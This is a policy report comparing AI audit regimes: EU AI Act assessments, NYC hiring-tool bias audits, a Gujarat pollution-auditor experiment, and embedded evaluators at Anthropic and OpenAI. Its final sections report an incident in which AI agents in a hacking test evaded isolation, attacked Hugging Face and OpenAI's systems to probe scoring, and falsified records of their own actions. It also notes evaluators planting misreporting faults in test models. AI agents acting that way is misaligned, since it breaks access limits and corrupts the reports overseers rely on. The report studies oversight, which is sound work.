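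The Act gives deployers this job because they are "best placed to understand" how they will use a system, according to the preamble quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. Officers at the benefits agency, for example, know that some claimants have seasonal jobs, and Article 27 would require them to consider such groups before launch. The preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the people affected, but the Act does not require them to. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that national governments may set stricter rules for these assessments, so some countries could make such consultation compulsory.

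### A hiring tool and a fracture detector

A company that develops software for ranking job applicants must first decide whether the software is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists job matching and ranking tools as examples of high-risk systems. Developers can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but they must document their reasons and register the system. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each decision.

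The hiring tool's developer then carries out the assessment itself. An employer that buys the tool must appoint someone to oversee the tool and must tell applicants that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights.

The fracture detector's manufacturer takes it to a notified body, which checks it against both medical device law and the AI Act in a single assessment. The hospital must then appoint someone to oversee it, probably a doctor.

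| | Hiring tool | Fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it before sale | Developer | Notified body |
| Who might oversee it | Recruiter | Doctor |
| Must the deployer assess effects on rights? | Only if it is a public body or provides public services | No |
| When the rules apply | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A public hospital that bought both products would have to assess the hiring tool's effects on fundamental rights but not the fracture detector's, because Article 27 covers only systems on the list of purposes. The Act also does not require a local safety case like the one English hospitals are supposed to write, so a hospital whose X-ray machine produces unusual images would have to discover any resulting errors by the detector through its own monitoring.

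If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest, nobody reads the other 950. The recruiter can reject a poor candidate whom the software ranked highly, but will not see a good one ranked 700th. Reading 50 of the other applications at random, at two minutes each, would take less than two hours and might reveal a serious fault. To find out whether the software ranks women lower than men with similar qualifications, someone would also have to analyse the scores of all 1,000 applicants. However much authority the employer gives the recruiter, they may need an engineer or a statistician for that analysis.

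### New dates and the supply of notified bodies

The rules for listed purposes such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act and the arrangements for conformity assessment.

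Systems already on the market when the rules take effect need no assessment until their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new copies. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, make only small changes and avoid the assessment for years. Boeing had a similar incentive when it described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

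Governments must designate notified bodies for the kinds of AI they assess. The amendments introduce separate codes for systems that process images or text, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as AI agents. Being competent to assess an X-ray reader does not qualify an organisation to assess an agent, so fewer bodies may be available for any one product than appear on the register.

To increase the supply of AI certifiers, lawmakers have made it easier for existing certifiers to move into the field. Notified bodies that assess medical devices and certain other products may assess the AI in them for now, if governments have checked their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for devices take effect. An organisation that certifies several types of product only has to apply once. These changes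 should help, but manufacturers could still face a queue in the summer of 2028 if governments process the applications slowly.

### Whether developers can grade themselves

When the Act was still a draft, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for stronger safeguards around developers' internal checks and for clear criteria in place of vague concepts. These proposals are related, because the vaguer a requirement is, the easier it is for a developer to conclude that it has complied.

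Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, apply the criticism to general-purpose models. They compare relying on internal tests alone to "model providers writing their own tests and subsequently grading themselves". They point out that EU law requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers, and cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings about conflicts of interest. Boeing is a good example, but Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, both had outside auditors. Outside assessment therefore does not remove the conflict when the company chooses and pays the assessor.

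Self-assessment has some value because it forces a developer to write down what it tested and why it thought the system was safe, and to do so again after any substantial modification. Regulators can demand these documents. If a company sold a hiring tool despite knowing that it marked down older applicants, the documents might prove it. But regulators need a reason to ask for them, and a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software ranked anyone else.

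The delays of 2026 only partly support the usual reply to the critics, that outside assessment would be slow and qualified assessors are too few. Hiring tools do not need a notified body, but lawmakers still had to postpone the rules for them by 16 months, mainly because the standards were not ready. Developers need clear criteria to assess their own systems properly, just as outside assessors do.

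The shortage of assessors is real, but it is partly a result of the rules. Few organisations will train people to assess hiring software when nobody is required to use them. The Commission could create demand, as American regulators did for model validators, by announcing that outside assessment will become compulsory for one purpose, such as hiring, on a date several years ahead. It already has the power to do this, but the condition that notified bodies must have enough capacity may encourage it to wait for assessors who will not be trained until outside assessment is required.

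### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model goes through a conformity assessment only if someone builds it into a high-risk system. Its developer has separate duties, which began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to Cooley. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this.

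Compulsory outside assessment was arguably the most disputed measure in the drafting of the Code, and industry representatives opposed it. Soder and Oueslati wanted it to be the default, with an exemption only if a developer searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They argued that this would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market, and would help small European companies that build products on these models but lack the bargaining power to demand proof of safety from the developers.

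The final Code of July 2025 adopted much of this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

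The exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and find none is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, and it should matter less as more enter the market. The exception for models about as safe as an earlier one could cause more trouble, because the developer makes the comparison. A company that releases several models a month has a strong incentive to find that each is about as safe as the last, and outside evaluators who might disagree would not test the new model.

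### Whether overseers will take the blame

Critics of human oversight worry that an overseer will take the blame for faults that nobody in that position could have caught. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the researcher Johann Laux described this with Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux noted that people at first blamed the pilots for the two Boeing crashes.

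In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin cites an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" and argues that people inevitably lose concentration when they passively watch a system that usually works. The driver was still at fault for watching television, but a company that relies on one person's attention as its last safeguard should expect that attention to lapse.

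Conscientious overseers can also be in an unfair position. Htin describes social workers who use software to help make child welfare decisions. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem by placing its duties on developers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. But an employer could still dismiss the overseer after an accident. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. The Act also requires developers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is unlikely to be enough, since doctors trained to question AI advice have still followed wrong answers in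 experiments.

Deployers may also treat oversight as paperwork. Companies often assume that an organisation chart proves they have appointed a suitable overseer, according to another IAPP article. Laux gave the example of a company that hands an employee two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then records that it has trained the overseer. He said the company would have to test the employee afterwards to find out whether the instructions work, though he conceded that this is slow and expensive.

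Htin proposes making companies legally responsible for designing the overseer's job well. A deployer would be negligent if it appointed an overseer without planning how that person and the software would work together. For instance, a judge using sentencing software might have to write down reasons before seeing its risk score. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard. This would move some of the blame to the people who can fix the system. However, a developer might avoid liability for a bad product if its paperwork was good, and the courts would act only after someone had been hurt.

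An ineffective overseer can also make matters worse. Laux cited studies in which people trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. If the overseer catches nothing, that trust is misplaced, and an employer may use the software more widely because of it. Employers could guard against this by recording how often overseers reject the software's advice and checking a sample of the cases where they accept it. An employer needs to know whether an overseer who never disagrees in a year has excellent software or has stopped checking.

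## Required outside audits in New York hiring and Gujarat factories

European developers will be able to assess their own hiring tools, but employers in New York City have needed an outside auditor since July 2023. Before using software to screen applicants or choose employees for promotion, they must commission a bias audit, which New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law was the first in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The employer or the software's vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and economists ran a randomised experiment there to see whether auditors would report more truthfully if the factories didn't choose and pay them.

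### Who counts as independent

An employer must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise no employer could hire an auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The rule requires auditors to be impartial but does not require any particular training, whereas a clinical safety officer in England needs a professional registration.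 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. That means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, so a company that wants to avoid an audit can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

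### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the group's impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

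The calculation is easy, but the answer depends on which applicants go into it. The city lets auditors combine data from different employers and different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's official example for doing this, because it can hide what happens in a particular job. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two kinds of job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
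|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 100 of 300 (33%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 1.05 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, and both ratios are below 0.8. When the two jobs are combined, women appear to do slightly better, because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. The published audit would give women a ratio of 1.00 and men 0.95, so readers would see no sign of a problem.

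For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the auditor still compares the share of each group that made the top 500. Women could be well represented in the top 500 and almost absent from the top 50.

### What the audit leaves out

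Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the calculation, and the city does not let auditors guess the missing information. In the city's example there are 250 such people, and Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84. If 50 of the 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for real tools could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

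The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish the group's numbers. This is statistically sensible, but it means that the audit provides the least information about some of the people with the most reason to worry. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

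The law also doesn't require the auditor to look at age, disability or pregnancy, or to check whether a high score predicts good work. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no standards for that data.

Most importantly, the employer does not have to act on the result of the compulsory audit, and the auditor has no power to stop a deployment. If an auditor found that a tool selects women half as often as men, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but somebody would have to enforce them.

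### What 391 employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%), notices to applicants from 13 (3%), and both from 11.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool did not need an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for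 shops or warehouses.

The audits that employers published looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. A companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. *Null Compliance* reports that interviewees from the audit industry said many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also recalled clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. These are recollections from people who sell audits, not a count, but they suggest that the published audits are a favourable selection.

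Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so good lawyers might well advise an employer to publish nothing, which lets it say the law doesn't apply.

Auditors also said they had trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which have no duties under the law, so employers and auditors usually cannot see the training data or how the model works. Some auditors worried that employers could use the vague rules to choose flattering data. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

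Later evidence is no more encouraging. After searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all of that software makes decisions, so fewer companies need an audit, but the gap is still very large. The city runs no public register of audits, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, so people could tell whether those employers' tools were getting fairer only if they had saved the earlier audits.

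### Who checks the auditors

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In findings published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Some concerned the auditor's independence, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells these audits. The officials had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

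All 32 companies had already published an audit, so this check could not identify employers that had published nothing. To find those employers, the city relied on complaints. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

The city replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and it promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate all 17 that the Comptroller had found. An employer that ignores the law is therefore still unlikely to be penalized if nobody complains.

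New York's experience is therefore a poor test of how good outside auditors are. The audits were narrow, many may never have appeared, and almost nobody checked them, so even a scrupulous auditor could have achieved little. Testing whether auditors tell the truth requires comparing their reports with an independent measurement, as the economists did in Gujarat.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

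Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that was strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit a factory more than three years in a row. The board could ban them for false reports.

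But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor known for strictness would lose customers and a lenient one could expect more. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors could not have taken all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

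With the pollution board's cooperation, the researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new arrangement, which ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
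3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to re-check some of them too.

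### What the re-checks found

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported what their clients wanted. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, they reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, but the re-checks showed 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of the factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% belonged. A reading slightly below the limit makes a factory look compliant and is more believable than a very low one.

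Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual arrangement falsely showed a factory as compliant. The new arrangement cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings, which the researchers considered genuine, shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air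 pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be punished. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest reports evidently mattered most to factories that risked these penalties. New York City's audit law doesn't penalize employers for a bad ratio, so better audits alone might not change what they do.

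Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, they cannot say how much each contributed. They doubt that higher fees would have worked alone, since an auditor nobody checks could simply keep the extra money. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The study lasted only two years, and given longer, the factories might have found ways to influence the re-checkers. It is still unusually strong evidence because it compares auditors' reports with actual pollution under two systems of pay.

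### Readings less settled than a smokestack

The Gujarat reforms depended on a second person being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles and a college finds 300 a few days later, the auditor will probably have to explain the difference. But AI auditors often disagree about what to measure. O'Neil (2023), who audits algorithms for a living, writes in *Dealing with High Impact AI* that debates about fairness often turn into technical arguments over dozens of competing metrics, and that no single checklist can establish the safety of every AI system. Two honest auditors could examine the same hiring tool, choose different metrics and reach opposite conclusions.

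A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the measurement in advance. O'Neil's method is to ask the people a system affects how it could fail them, then agree on a precise test. A lender might have to show, for instance, that average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups after accounting for credit scores. Anyone with the data could repeat that calculation. Choosing the test and threshold is a policy decision that the auditor should not have to make.

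New York has already chosen its measurement, the impact ratio. It is at least as easy to repeat as a smokestack reading, because a second auditor can use the same records and should get the same answer. The city could re-check one audit in five at little cost. That would expose false arithmetic and perhaps undisclosed gaps in the data, though it would not make the ratio a better measure of fairness.

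Tying evaluators' pay to their accuracy is much harder with frontier models. An outside team may spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and fail. A second team might succeed because it was more skilled or luckier, or because the developer had changed the model in the meantime. Taking away the first team's bonus would then penalize bad luck as well as carelessness. Evaluators might also avoid difficult questions and stick to tests that give the same answer every time, which would make their reports more consistent but less useful.

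One alternative is to test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government laboratory could do the same by training a model with a hidden fault, such as a tendency to misreport its work, and giving it to evaluators alongside real models. This would measure the evaluators' skill and honesty without requiring a perfect measure of safety, but only for the kinds of fault the laboratory had thought to plant.

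Even if re-checks work badly for frontier models, the rest of the Gujarat result still supports removing auditors' incentive to please their clients. The case is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, because it is harder to prove a report false and so easier for an auditor to favor the client. However, nobody has run a comparable experiment with AI auditors.

### Paying auditors through a pool or a clearinghouse

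Two recent proposals would stop AI developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from companies that opt in, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The federation complains that AI safety claims now rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by firms they select. That is true of most audits, though government institutes also test some models.

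The federation proposes that federal agencies supervise private auditors rather than do the audits themselves, because it argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made the agencies less independent and more exposed to party politics. But a clearinghouse under government oversight could come under the same political pressure. Officials who decide which auditor examines which company could greatly help a company they favour. Random assignment among qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, would leave them less discretion.

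Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, prefer a fund run by an independent non-profit. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start it. An independent manager would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.

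Both plans could be weak if participation is voluntary. A company that expects a bad report can stay out, much as a New York employer can decide that the law does not cover its software. A large contributor could also threaten to leave. Gujarat had a similar problem even though the law required audits. About three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. The new arrangement did not change this. A compulsory levy would be more secure, but legislators would have to pass it and decide who must pay.

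A more practical objection is that AI auditors are not interchangeable. An expert in biological weapons cannot take over a test of an AI's hacking skills, and a new team may need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better in complicated fields such as financial auditing. A clearinghouse could match auditors to subjects and appoint them for several years, but this would give them more time to grow close to the company. More specialised work also leaves fewer candidates to choose from at random.

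Changing who pays the fee leaves other conflicts of interest in place. Many people able to assess frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. Others may hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie want independence rules as well as a fund, and Illinois has written such rules for the audits it will require from 2028. In the EU, the AI Office assigns the assessor for a few systems, but the developer still pays.

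Enron showed that an auditor's concern for its reputation is not a sufficient safeguard. Duflo and colleagues think that concern works better when there are only a few auditors, but that it is still unreliable unless a regulator monitors them.

New York would be a good place to test a different arrangement, because its audits are cheap and easy to repeat. The city could collect a fixed fee from a random half of the employers that need an audit, assign their auditors and re-check a sample of the audits, while the other half continued to hire their own auditors. It would first have to find out which employers use the software, something it has declined to do.

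## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI evaluators now work inside the companies they assess, unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, who visited each factory three times a year. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators have similar skills to the companies' engineers but work for outside organisations.

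Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company, such as whether it monitors every place where employees use the model. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four evaluators, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the main model in the attack was internal, so a check before public release would have come too late.

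### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions but does not want to publish everything behind them, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can see this information and tell the public what they conclude from it. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

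*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. The company can require narrow redactions, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depends on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR largely meets this standard. Its policy is to refuse payment for such assessments, though it accepts free use of a company's models for its experiments. In August METR announced that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months.

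The consulting firm Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, does not pass as easily. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a second source of income to protect, as Enron's auditor did.

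### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements offer less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Each organisation has a different task:

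| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
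| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is hardly an outside check. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The rules about talking to employees are strict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement, and those conditions include a list of employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from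 employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Such rules might discourage an OpenAI engineer from raising doubts about a model, much as Boeing's rules kept its engineers from speaking freely to the FAA. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

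OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the Hugging Face investigators had worked under that rule, the public would have learned little about the main model involved. However, Transluce will reveal which requests OpenAI refused and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees release decisions, so it could act on a serious warning even if the public never reads it.

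OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies this time so that attackers don't learn about a flaw before it is fixed. A delay is sensible for a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but a delayed warning about a new model would be much less useful to the customers already relying on it.

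Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides its computing, devices and workspace. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If OpenAI dislikes the first results, it can let the pilot end without having to expel anyone.

### What the Hugging Face investigators established

The most detailed public account of what outside evaluators can find out predates these agreements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI in July and August by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

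The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. Agents also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

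OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the records of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that they had records from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Reviewers without technical skill would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the records were sufficient.

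The investigators still had to trust OpenAI on some points. They could request data but not search the company's systems themselves, and they relied on its statement that the records were unredacted. Many records were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they expect others remain. Some of the agents on the message board had been running on the same model. Future investigators could reduce this dependence by having another company's model check part of the analysis, if the host company allowed it.

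The seven questions agreed beforehand were mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate. They also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report is therefore a good account of the attack but gives a gatekeeper little basis for deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume similar tests.

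### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR criticised Anthropic before receiving its current access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the automation of AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

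For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have found it hard to make that argument. However, the review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it discusses, so it could not affect what Anthropic did with the models that summer.

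On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR freely share its own main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR described the redacted evidence in general terms and added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see how much is missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

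Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. By this measure, six days at OpenAI produced a more useful public report than the deeper access at Anthropic, perhaps because an evaluator who sees more of a company's work also sees more secrets that can't be published. A government office that could read the unredacted evidence would help, because it could check METR's judgement from outside both organisations.

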